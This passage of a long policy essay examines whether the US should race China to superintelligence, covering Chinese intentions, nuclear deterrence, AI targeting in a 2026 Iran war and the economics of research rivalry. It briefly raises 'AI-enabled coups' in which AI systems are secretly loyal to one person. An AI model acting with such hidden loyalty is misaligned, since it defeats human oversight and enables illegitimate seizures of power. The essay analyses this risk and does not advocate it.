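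Chinese companies spend far less on these goals than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, according to Qian. The Cipher Brief describes ordinary commercial aims at Zhipu, which earns most of its revenue from setting up AI for businesses, and at Alibaba, which gives models away to attract customers to its cloud. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress". Kyle Chan, a China researcher at Brookings, lists these as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

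However, low spending does not prove low ambition, because a company that wanted superintelligence but could not get the chips would look much like one that did not want it. Chan's explanation includes constraints on the industry as well as government policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer chips and less capital.

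Some Chinese scientists also expect a different route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, the work on robots that American analysts usually count as diffusion is also research towards AGI.

### Is the race a "dangerous fiction"?

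In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance over the world. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He still finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader in such a race keep its advantage indefinitely.

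Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing, and note that AI lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Most leading Chinese laboratories also release open-weight models, which would be a strange way to pursue lasting dominance.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. If American leaders act as though China were racing, Chinese leaders may decide they must race too. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America saw a sign of this at a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025, just as the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how American language could weaken Chinese officials and researchers who favour caution.

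A related claim is that American companies are mainly racing each other. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in a post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Chinese models are several months behind, so the company most likely to overtake an American laboratory next month is another American one. Competition at home may therefore explain why the companies move so fast, but China still limits how much they think they can slow down. In a passage quoted by Qian, Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

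The claim that the race story is American needs qualifying, because Chinese state media also talk about winning. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, show that the state news agency Xinhua celebrated DeepSeek's R1 model as putting China ahead of the United States. Xinhua was boasting about technology and surviving American chip controls, so this is evidence of national rivalry but not of a plan for superintelligence. Other Chinese statements reject the race framing. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, calls it "deeply misleading" because supply chains, researchers and open-source projects cross borders. That is a fair point, but a country that is behind has reason to play down the race even if it is trying to catch up.

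American behaviour is inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If loose controls and open models show that China is not racing, it is hard to say that the United States is racing wholeheartedly.

### Capabilities and intentions

People who accept this reading of China's intentions can still argue that it should not reassure anyone. Intentions are hard to judge from abroad, and leaders can change them quickly. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so a careful government should plan for what a rival could do.

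The Chinese state has shown that it can change direction fast. The Five-Year Plan included AI agents only months after they became popular. Trivium China calls the state's speed of response "sometimes startling". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in the DigiChina forum that China's hierarchical system can align laws, permits and local trials quickly once it decides a sector is strategic. Robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities have allowed commercial services in only six. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

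The reply also works if Beijing never changes its mind. A Chinese company that copies American progress for commercial reasons could build superintelligence some months after an American company did, or first if the American companies paused for long enough. How long a pause that would take depends on how fast Chinese laboratories could advance without newer American models to learn from, and nobody has tested that.

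But an argument from China's capabilities has to rest on what China can actually do, and Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese plans for achievements and raw resources for usable ones. A shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and a change of policy wouldn't fix it. Schaefer thinks the Chinese state can do little more to speed up chip development. If the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, an American company with a fifth of the US total would have about three times as much as all of China. Beijing would start behind such a company even if it put every chip in the country into one programme. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference, and the compute estimate may be wrong. Still, other countries would probably have time to notice a change in Chinese policy before it produced superintelligence.

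Planning for the worst a rival could do has gone wrong before. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, according to an article summarised by Minval Politika. The forecast was based on how much Soviet factories could produce, but the Soviet Union chose to build far fewer.

Planning for the worst can also change what the rival chooses. This is the security dilemma. One state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. The argument from capabilities is therefore a good reason to watch Chinese chip production and protect American models from theft, because those steps make sense whatever China intends. It is a weaker reason for policies that are justified only if China is already racing to superintelligence.

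### What would show that China had begun to race

Researchers can look for a change of course in public sources. CSET's *China’s Advanced AI Research* describes a project that tracked who in China was taking steps towards general AI, using lists of keywords and other indicators. For a state-led race to superintelligence, the most informative signs would be these:

- The government gives one AGI programme exclusive use of a very large computing cluster, or makes companies hand over their chips.
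- AGI or superintelligence appears in the annual work report with a deadline and a budget.
- Officials order leading laboratories to stop releasing their best models, and restrict what researchers publish and where they travel.
- State spending on training frontier models reaches tens of billions of dollars a year.
- Planners move chips from factories, hospitals and consumer services to frontier training, and accept that AI will spread more slowly.

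Most of these signs could have another explanation. A large cluster might serve thousands of customers, and Chorzempa notes that the plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to close their models, which they might do just to earn more. Moving chips away from everyday uses would be the strongest sign, because the government would be giving up something it has publicly promised.

A secret programme would not announce a budget or a deadline, so the lack of either is only weak evidence that no such programme exists. But it would need a great many advanced chips, and these are now so scarce in China that other companies would probably notice if a secret programme took them.

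## Does being ahead make a country safer?

Even if China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, a lead over China might make the United States safer. Supporters of the race make the modest argument that better AI helps a country deter attacks and defend itself, as better radar or aircraft would. They also make a stronger argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage and could dominate all the others permanently.

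The modest form of the claim is easy to accept but justifies little. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to affect deterrence, the use of force abroad, the resources behind national power and how well states understand events around them. But a country that falls behind in one military technology can often compensate with others, so governments weigh this kind of lead against what they must give up to get it. Only the strong form could justify giving up almost anything to win.

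### The strong case, step by step

The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version in his essay series Situational Awareness (*The Free World Must Prevail*, 2024). His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research, and progress speeds up sharply.
2. The country that is slightly ahead at that point pulls further ahead.
3. It develops weapons and hacking tools that no rival can resist, even a rival with nuclear arms.
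4. It uses this power to stay on top permanently. If its government is authoritarian, its own citizens can never remove it either.

Aschenbrenner supports the third step with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects billions of automated scientists to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. In his scenario, better sensors would find hidden submarines, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

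The fourth step depends on robots being more obedient than people. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might one day refuse an order or join a coup, but robots programmed to obey would do neither.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that covers all levers of power and lasts indefinitely. A country could therefore win a war, or dominate world markets for a decade, without having one.

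The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by proposing a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Congress would fund long contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its top priority rating for industrial orders. The commission defined AGI as AI that is "as good as or better than" people in every area of thought, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. The recommendation's goal is "U.S. AGI leadership", but it doesn't explain what the country would gain by reaching AGI first.

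Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, compares two futures. In one, the United States stops Chinese laboratories from getting American chips and copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China cannot match the best of them until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States does nothing, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and the Chinese government puts AI to use faster than democracies do. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute would grow into a lasting lead in AI, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and because models will increasingly help to build their successors.

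Anthropic's argument is milder than Aschenbrenner's. The company wants democracies to set the rules for AI and fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use it for repression and war. But it rejects the idea of a finish line and does not say that the leading country could disarm a nuclear power. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so the policies it recommends would help its business.

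### Does a small lead grow?

The first step is plausible. Rendall and colleagues think the process may already have begun, because AI agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They were judging a situation nobody had seen, but their answers show that the idea is not confined to people who favour a race.

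Aschenbrenner accepts that a lead of months would be decisive only if AI improved itself very rapidly, and his figures show how much acceleration the strong case needs. If progress ran ten times faster than normal, a country would have to be two or three years ahead to match the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War. At that speed, the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be worth 10 to 20 years. American models are now about six and a half months ahead, so matching the Gulf War lead would take progress roughly 37 to 55 times faster than normal.

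So far the American lead has not grown, and on Epoch AI's index it was widest in May 2024. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China in 2024, and almost twelve times as much private investment, without gaining a durable lead in capability. If advantages in resources compounded reliably, the lead should have grown. But AI has only recently begun to do much AI research, so the past is a weak guide to what happens when AI does most of that research.

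Leads shrink partly because competitors copy each other. A competitor can learn that an idea works without learning how, as when DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's reasoning model o1. According to Arbel and Tokson, o1 also shifted the contest from chips and data towards better algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate themselves. Meta, in turn, reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

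A competitor can also use distillation, as in the campaigns that Anthropic reported. Arbel and Tokson add that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced jokes from GPT-4. A company can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself. Anthropic partly did so in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But a company that withholds a model gives up sales, and competitors still find out what is possible.

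A country could lose its lead in models overnight if a rival stole the models' weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who has a model's weights has the model. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal both their methods and their weights. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Miles Brundage lists a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and a reported theft of trade secrets from Google in 2024. He adds that Anthropic had only recently claimed to be secure against sophisticated attackers who did not work for a government.

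Theft would do less damage to a lead in chips than to a lead in models, because a lead in chips rests on factories. The long leads in stealth aircraft and chip lithography rest on factories too. Anyone can copy a stolen model, but running a billion automated scientists would take an enormous number of chips. A thief with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could run only about a sixteenth as many.

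Copying and theft weaken the case for speed more than the case for secrecy. If a country spends more to train a better model and then lets a rival steal it, it has paid for both sides' progress. People who believe the strong case should therefore want secure laboratories before faster ones. Aschenbrenner calls for laboratories to be locked down very soon.

### Could the leader disarm a nuclear rival?

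Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, which makes the Gulf War a poor guide to a conflict between the United States and China. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the RAND collection, argues that this is why North Korea can deter an invasion despite having a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population. He thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to change this.

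To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of the other side's weapons first or stop every one that was launched. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to hit submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and buried stores at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. Suppose there were 200 targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 13%. At 99.9% for each target, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one survived. In a real attack the outcomes would be linked, since one software fault might save dozens of weapons and one successful hack might disable them all. But the attacker could not reliably calculate the odds.

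Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every kind of nuclear attack. Fearon suggests a threatened country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory or release them from underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Rendall and colleagues reply that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They argue that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he objects that we can't reason about policy at all if we assume such an AI could have any power that physics permits. Racing to get those powers would also make little sense, because nobody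 could trust even their own government with them.

Fearon's argument is weaker on timing. A country that felt threatened could hide its weapons better or build more of them, but that might take years, and an intelligence explosion might take months. For a while, a first strike could look more promising than it does today. Fearon doubts that a leader would take the risk, given how much could go wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* likewise argues that a first strike would have to meet many demanding technical conditions before the expected retaliation became bearable. Even so, racing is dangerous because a rival that feared a first strike might act rashly in a crisis.

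If Fearon is right, his argument applies to the United States as well as to China. If China built superintelligence first, an American arsenal that could survive it would still deter an invasion.

### From inventions to weapons

After an AI designs a better drone, a military still has to build it and put it into use. Fearon points out that this takes factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions, and that people in large organisations disagree about those decisions. Anthropic expects a government to put new AI capabilities into the field "in weeks, not years". Both could be right, because armed forces can install new hacking or targeting software quickly, if their own rules allow it, but they can't field submarines or a million drones that fast.

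*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a study of earlier general-purpose technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, and better AI is unlikely to bring dominance quickly. *Against racing to AGI* also questions whether there is a single level of AI that defeats everything below it. If progress is gradual, the leader might need to be several levels ahead, and a lead of a few months might not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the paper by Rendall and colleagues.

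Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build more robots and so remove the limits on production. But he also writes that if there is one thing China does better than the United States, it is building. If factory capacity still limits production, the country with slightly worse AI and much more industry could field the new weapons first.

### Could dominance become permanent?

The fear of permanent dictatorship combines two dangers. An authoritarian state could dominate the world, which would require getting past its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or it could use AI to make its rule at home unbreakable. It does not need to be ahead in AI to do the second. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against people in Xinjiang, according to Anthropic. A government could automate much more of its repression with models a year behind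 the American frontier. An American lead would delay its access to the most capable tools, but would not stop it from getting useful ones.

An American monopoly would also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could empower a dictator inside the United States. Fearon cites research on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state or the leader of an AI project seizes power with AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. The robots that would protect a Chinese dictator from a coup would protect an American one just as well. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution's checks and balances, but these also depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order.

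The strong case is therefore possible but poorly supported. It requires AI that improves itself very rapidly, laboratories that are secure against theft, factories that keep up with the inventions, and rivals who fail to protect their nuclear weapons in time. Even a small chance of permanent tyranny deserves a great deal of effort, as a supporter could argue, but the obvious uses of that effort are securing model weights and making nuclear forces harder to attack, which help no matter which country is ahead. Trying to reach superintelligence sooner could cause some of the disasters it is meant to prevent.

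### AI in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is evidence for the modest case. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), preparing target lists took staff hours in earlier wars, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. That speed is a military advantage, though the United States was far stronger than Iran even without it.

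Being ahead did not protect American soldiers from an ordinary drone. On 1 March, an undetected Iranian drone hit a command post in Kuwait and killed six of them. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that allied forces intercepted most of the attacks in those hours. But an officer who survived told Congress that the post had "no dedicated protection" against drones.

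On the first day of the war, two American missiles also struck an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, so most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

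Those officials describe a chain of errors that began long before anyone used Maven. American databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. The site went into Maven under its old label and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and none of their remaining staff reviewed the site.

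No published evidence shows that an AI system decided to attack the school in Minab. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* quotes no such finding, and reports the American commander's statement that humans had the final say over targets. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault and that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

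It is also unclear whether slower planning would have saved the school. The wrong label was already in the database, and people working without Maven might have trusted it too, but they would have had more time to look at the pictures. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence on a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests software could help prevent such errors if its makers designed it to look for them.

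A later experiment raises doubts about whether better models would have helped. The testing company Vals gave AI models satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. The test was much simpler than real targeting, and Opus 5.5 came out months after the strike, so the result is not evidence of what happened in February. But Opus 5.5 was one of the most capable models available, so greater capability did not prevent the error in this test. Anthropic responded that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

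The war shows that AI can help a military act faster, and that speed is dangerous when the information is wrong. Whether a country becomes safer depends partly on the people who check the targets, and a country that is a year ahead in AI could still lose the benefit of its lead by cutting their jobs.

### Where a lead does help

The best recent support for the modest case comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic says its model Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

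These are a company's statements about its own product, but they describe a benefit that does not require superintelligence or lasting dominance. The cyber lead of four to seven months that government tests found in July 2026 gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. Defenders benefit only if the developer in the leading country shares the model with the people who maintain important software, and if hospitals and power companies install the repairs.

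A lead could also matter in a war over territory that neither side would risk nuclear destruction to hold. Fearon's main example is Taiwan. If China had much better AI for targeting, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. He expects AI to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground. He makes an exception for a country that could find every flaw in its own networks while shutting down its enemy's communications. That ability would help greatly in a conventional war, at least for a short time.

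These are good reasons to want an American lead in cyber defence and in the protection of forces near Taiwan. They are much weaker reasons for a general race to build the most capable model. A few months' delay in repairing a power grid's software might leave the grid open to hackers, but the same delay to a new chatbot would not expose Taiwan to attack.

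## Does rivalry between states make them richer?

A new chatbot might make the country that builds it richer even if it does nothing for Taiwan's defence. Officials who promise prosperity from the AI race usually claim both that rivalry speeds up innovation, because a government under pressure pays for research it would otherwise neglect, and that the leading country keeps most of the gains. Either claim could be true without the other. Rivalry might produce inventions that enrich everybody, including the rival, and a country might profit from being first at something it would have done anyway.

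### Why a threat might help

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, asks in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) why some countries are so much better at science and technology than others. He looks for the answer in politics, because he finds that institutions and policies do not explain the difference. New technology creates winners and losers, and he writes that "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation". The owners of an old industry might ask for protection, for example, or regions without laboratories might press the government to spend its research budget on something else. A military or economic threat from abroad can outweigh these objections, because defeat would hurt the losers even more. Taylor calls his theory "creative insecurity", and expects the most innovation where threats from abroad are greater than tensions at home.

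The theory gives the race framing some support, but a threat helps only if it outweighs domestic conflict, so a deeply divided country may gain little from having a rival. Taylor is also explaining how innovative whole countries are, which does not tell us whether a particular industry needs pressure from a rival. American companies were already investing heavily in AI for their own reasons.

Critics of the race framing also object to something close to Taylor's mechanism. A foreign threat speeds up innovation by weakening domestic opposition, but some of the opponents may have good reasons. If a technology costs them more than it earns everyone else, overriding them makes the country poorer even though it innovates more.

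Taylor uses statistics and case studies, but threatened countries differ from safe ones in many other ways, so the threat's effect is hard to isolate. Economists have come closer by studying cases in which a military or political contest, rather than commercial promise, determined where research money went.

### What defence research did for companies

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether public research money leads companies to spend more on research themselves or merely replaces their spending. They used data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, the researchers used only predicted changes in each industry's defence research money, since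 defence budgets rise and fall mostly for military reasons.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies increased their own research by roughly 5%, and productivity rose too. Private research in the same industry also increased in other countries, so the country that paid did not keep all the benefits.

Defence budgets often grow because of a rival, so this study comes closer than most to testing whether rivalry makes states richer. But it measures the effect of extra public money, and the American AI industry is mainly privately funded. Adding 10% to a few billion dollars of federal research spending would make little difference to companies that invest hundreds of billions.

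The productivity gain is also in dispute. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tracked productivity for 15 years after every major change in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War. More money for civilian research raised productivity, mostly after eight years or longer, but they found little evidence that more money for defence research did. Two likely reasons are that the military keeps much of its work secret and spends more on developing products than on basic knowledge, though the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. If Fieldhouse and Mertens are right, a government that responded to China by moving AI research into classified programmes would give up some of the economic benefit.

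### Wartime laboratories and the moon landing

The Second World War produced a much larger push. Before it, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945 a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for work including radar, penicillin, early computing and the beginnings of the atomic bomb. At the peak, nearly one in eight American patents came from federally funded research.

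In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, and measured what share of each cluster's patents in the 1940s came from the agency's contracts. Heavily and lightly funded clusters had followed the same trend before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded ones were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters that had received no funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, communications patents in 1965 were more than ten times their prewar level.

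This growth came from other companies moving in, people founding new ones, and researchers building on each other's work, rather than from the wartime contractors. Gross and Sampat also compared the United States with Britain and France, and found that in the technologies the agency had funded most, American patenting grew over 50% more after the war than foreign patenting. This is good evidence that an emergency research programme can give a country a lasting advantage in invention.

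The study is weaker evidence about wealth, because patents are not income and Gross and Sampat cannot tell how many of the new jobs were additional and how many moved from elsewhere. Their comparison allows for a general slump in post-war Britain and France, but not for war damage that hit electronics harder than other fields. They also doubt that the results apply to today's larger, more global research system. In 1940 there was little federal research money for the agency to add to, whereas an AI programme now would join an industry that already has a great deal of research money.

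The space race, which the Action Plan invokes, has a less impressive economic record, although rivalry certainly increased NASA's funding. The agency's budget rose from about 0.9% of federal spending in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966, and by 1965 its contractors employed 376,700 people.

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, asked what the economy got in return. NASA chose strong companies that might have grown anyway, so comparing places by how much NASA spent there could mislead. They instead used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology, which showed what getting into space required. They searched for the same technical terms in American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had the right skills before the race began. They then followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

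*Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview for the American Economic Association, reports that the favoured industries grew by 35–50% compared with others. But the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The companies got bigger without clearly becoming more productive, and each dollar NASA spent produced about 30 cents of extra output. The effect was not much larger by the early 1990s, when any slower benefits should have begun to appear.

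The figure of 30 cents is uncertain. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Kantor and Whalley (2023) put the extra output at about $1.60 per dollar. They also noted that their method leaves out the money NASA spent at universities and in its own laboratories, and any benefits abroad or outside manufacturing. These omissions may explain why Fieldhouse and Mertens, who looked at the whole economy, found large returns to civilian research even though much of the extra money went to NASA. Neither version of the paper shows any sign that new technology made neighbouring companies more productive.

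Kantor's explanation is that the moon programme mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. He told Florida State University (2026) that "the geopolitical benefits were real". Whalley argues that people should judge such a mission by how much they value completing it. That standard is fair to Apollo, whose purpose was to beat the Soviet Union, but it is a problem for anyone who defends an AI race by pointing to the industries that Apollo supposedly created.

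Like wartime electronics, AI is useful in many industries, so its benefits could spread much further than those of a moon rocket. But like Apollo, the American AI effort depends on a few large companies. In 1965, NASA's top ten contractors received nearly 70% of its contract money. Rivalry can make a government spend more on research, but history suggests that the return depends on whether other people can use the results.

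### Does the leader keep the gains?

The argument for being first is that the company with the best model attracts the most customers, and their money pays for the chips to train the next one. Customers build products around the model and would find it expensive to change supplier. Foreign governments and companies adopt the technical standards that come with it. On this argument, the leading country then collects profits, wages and taxes from the rest of the world for as long as the advantage lasts.

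Something like this has happened in the chip industry. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the company made a profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter on sales of $115.8 billion. A company can keep more than half its revenue as profit only if its customers have few alternatives.

Buyers of AI models have more choice. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, weeks after several other models came out. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model did about as well at coding tasks as two of Anthropic's best models, at roughly half the cost per task. When buyers can get the same work for half the price, the more expensive company has to cut its price or offer something better. Either way, much of the gain goes to the people who use AI,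 wherever they live. Because competitors also learn quickly from each other's releases, an advantage in models seldom lasts as long as one in chips.

AI models are probably becoming interchangeable for routine work, while the leading developer can still charge more for the hardest tasks until a competitor catches up. American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones, yet OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than their Chinese competitors. Part of that difference may reflect trust, habit, lower Chinese prices and China's shortage of chips for serving customers. Part of it probably reflects quality, since American models are further ahead on difficult software work than on familiar problems, and a customer with a hard problem may pay a lot for the only model that can solve it.

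If most of the value ends up with users, a country gains more from using AI well than from inventing it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reaches a similar conclusion from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies faster than their rivals did. The usual view, which he disputes, is that a country rises by dominating the newest industry, such as cotton or chemicals, and earning large profits before others can copy it.

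One of Ding's main examples is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemicals but the United States became the most productive economy. He attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American companies used to make goods such as sewing machines and bicycles. This required a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers more than it required the best scientists. He finds a similar pattern a century later. Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses put computers to use more widely, and Japan did not overtake the United States as many Americans had feared it would.

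Ding's argument rests on a handful of cases, each of which has other possible explanations. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said his book is meant to explain how technology made Britain more productive, if technology drove its rise, and not everything about why Britain became a great power.

AI could also break the pattern. Steam and electricity took decades to spread, so countries that were slow to invent had time to become good at using them. If AI spreads within a few years, differences in how quickly countries adopt it may matter less. And if AI takes over research, the inventor's advantage might grow before anyone else could catch up. Countries can still compete on Ding's account, because one could overtake another by putting AI to work faster, and China's current plans look like an attempt to do that. But his findings undermine the assumption that the country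 with the best model will also become the richest. They suggest that American officials who want to stay ahead economically should worry at least as much about training technicians and helping ordinary companies adopt AI.

### Do countries compete as companies do?

The economist Paul Krugman would also object to the word "ahead". In *Competitiveness* (1994), he attacked politicians who spoke of countries as if they were large corporations. A company that cannot pay its workers and suppliers goes out of business, but a country does not. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals, because hardly any of Coca-Cola's sales go to people who work for Pepsi, but rich countries are one another's customers and suppliers. When a foreign economy becomes more productive, its people can buy more American goods and sell Americans better or cheaper ones.

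Krugman tested this with American data. If foreign competition were making Americans poorer, the price of their exports would fall relative to the price of their imports, and their purchasing power would grow more slowly than their output. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85% a year and purchasing power per hour by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, a bad period for American living standards, the figures were 0.73% and 0.65%. Slower productivity growth at home explained 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power growth. Exports were only about 10% of the economy, so most of what Americans consumed depended on how productive other Americans were.

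Critics thought this dangerously complacent. ITIF (2011), a technology policy think tank in Washington, answered that refusing to believe in a race is "a sure sign that you're going to lose". It pointed to its own ranking of 40 countries and regions, in which the United States had improved its innovation competitiveness least over the previous decade. But a country can improve more slowly than others and still get richer, so the ranking does not show whether the others' progress was harming the United States, which was Krugman's question.

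His argument has limits that matter for AI. He accepted that trade could hurt a country in principle. A foreign company with a monopoly on AI, for example, could charge Americans whatever they could afford. He also accepted that countries compete for status and power. A richer China could buy more weapons even if its growth made Americans better off, so his argument doesn't show whether that growth would threaten American security.

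Still, his test is useful. Imagine an economy that produces $30 trillion a year and loses $100 billion of foreign AI sales to a competitor. The loss is at most a third of 1% of output, and smaller if the workers and chips can be put to other uses. If a cheap foreign model then helped raise productivity across the economy by 1%, the country would gain $300 billion. An American hospital that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers gets an input for less, whatever the effect on OpenAI. It might have security reasons to avoid the model, but doing so would raise its costs.

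### The American boom of 2026

Supporters of the race can point to a strong American economy. Axios (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that growth was faster than the government had first estimated, thanks to consumer spending and business investment in AI. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, Reuters (2026) reports that the large cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

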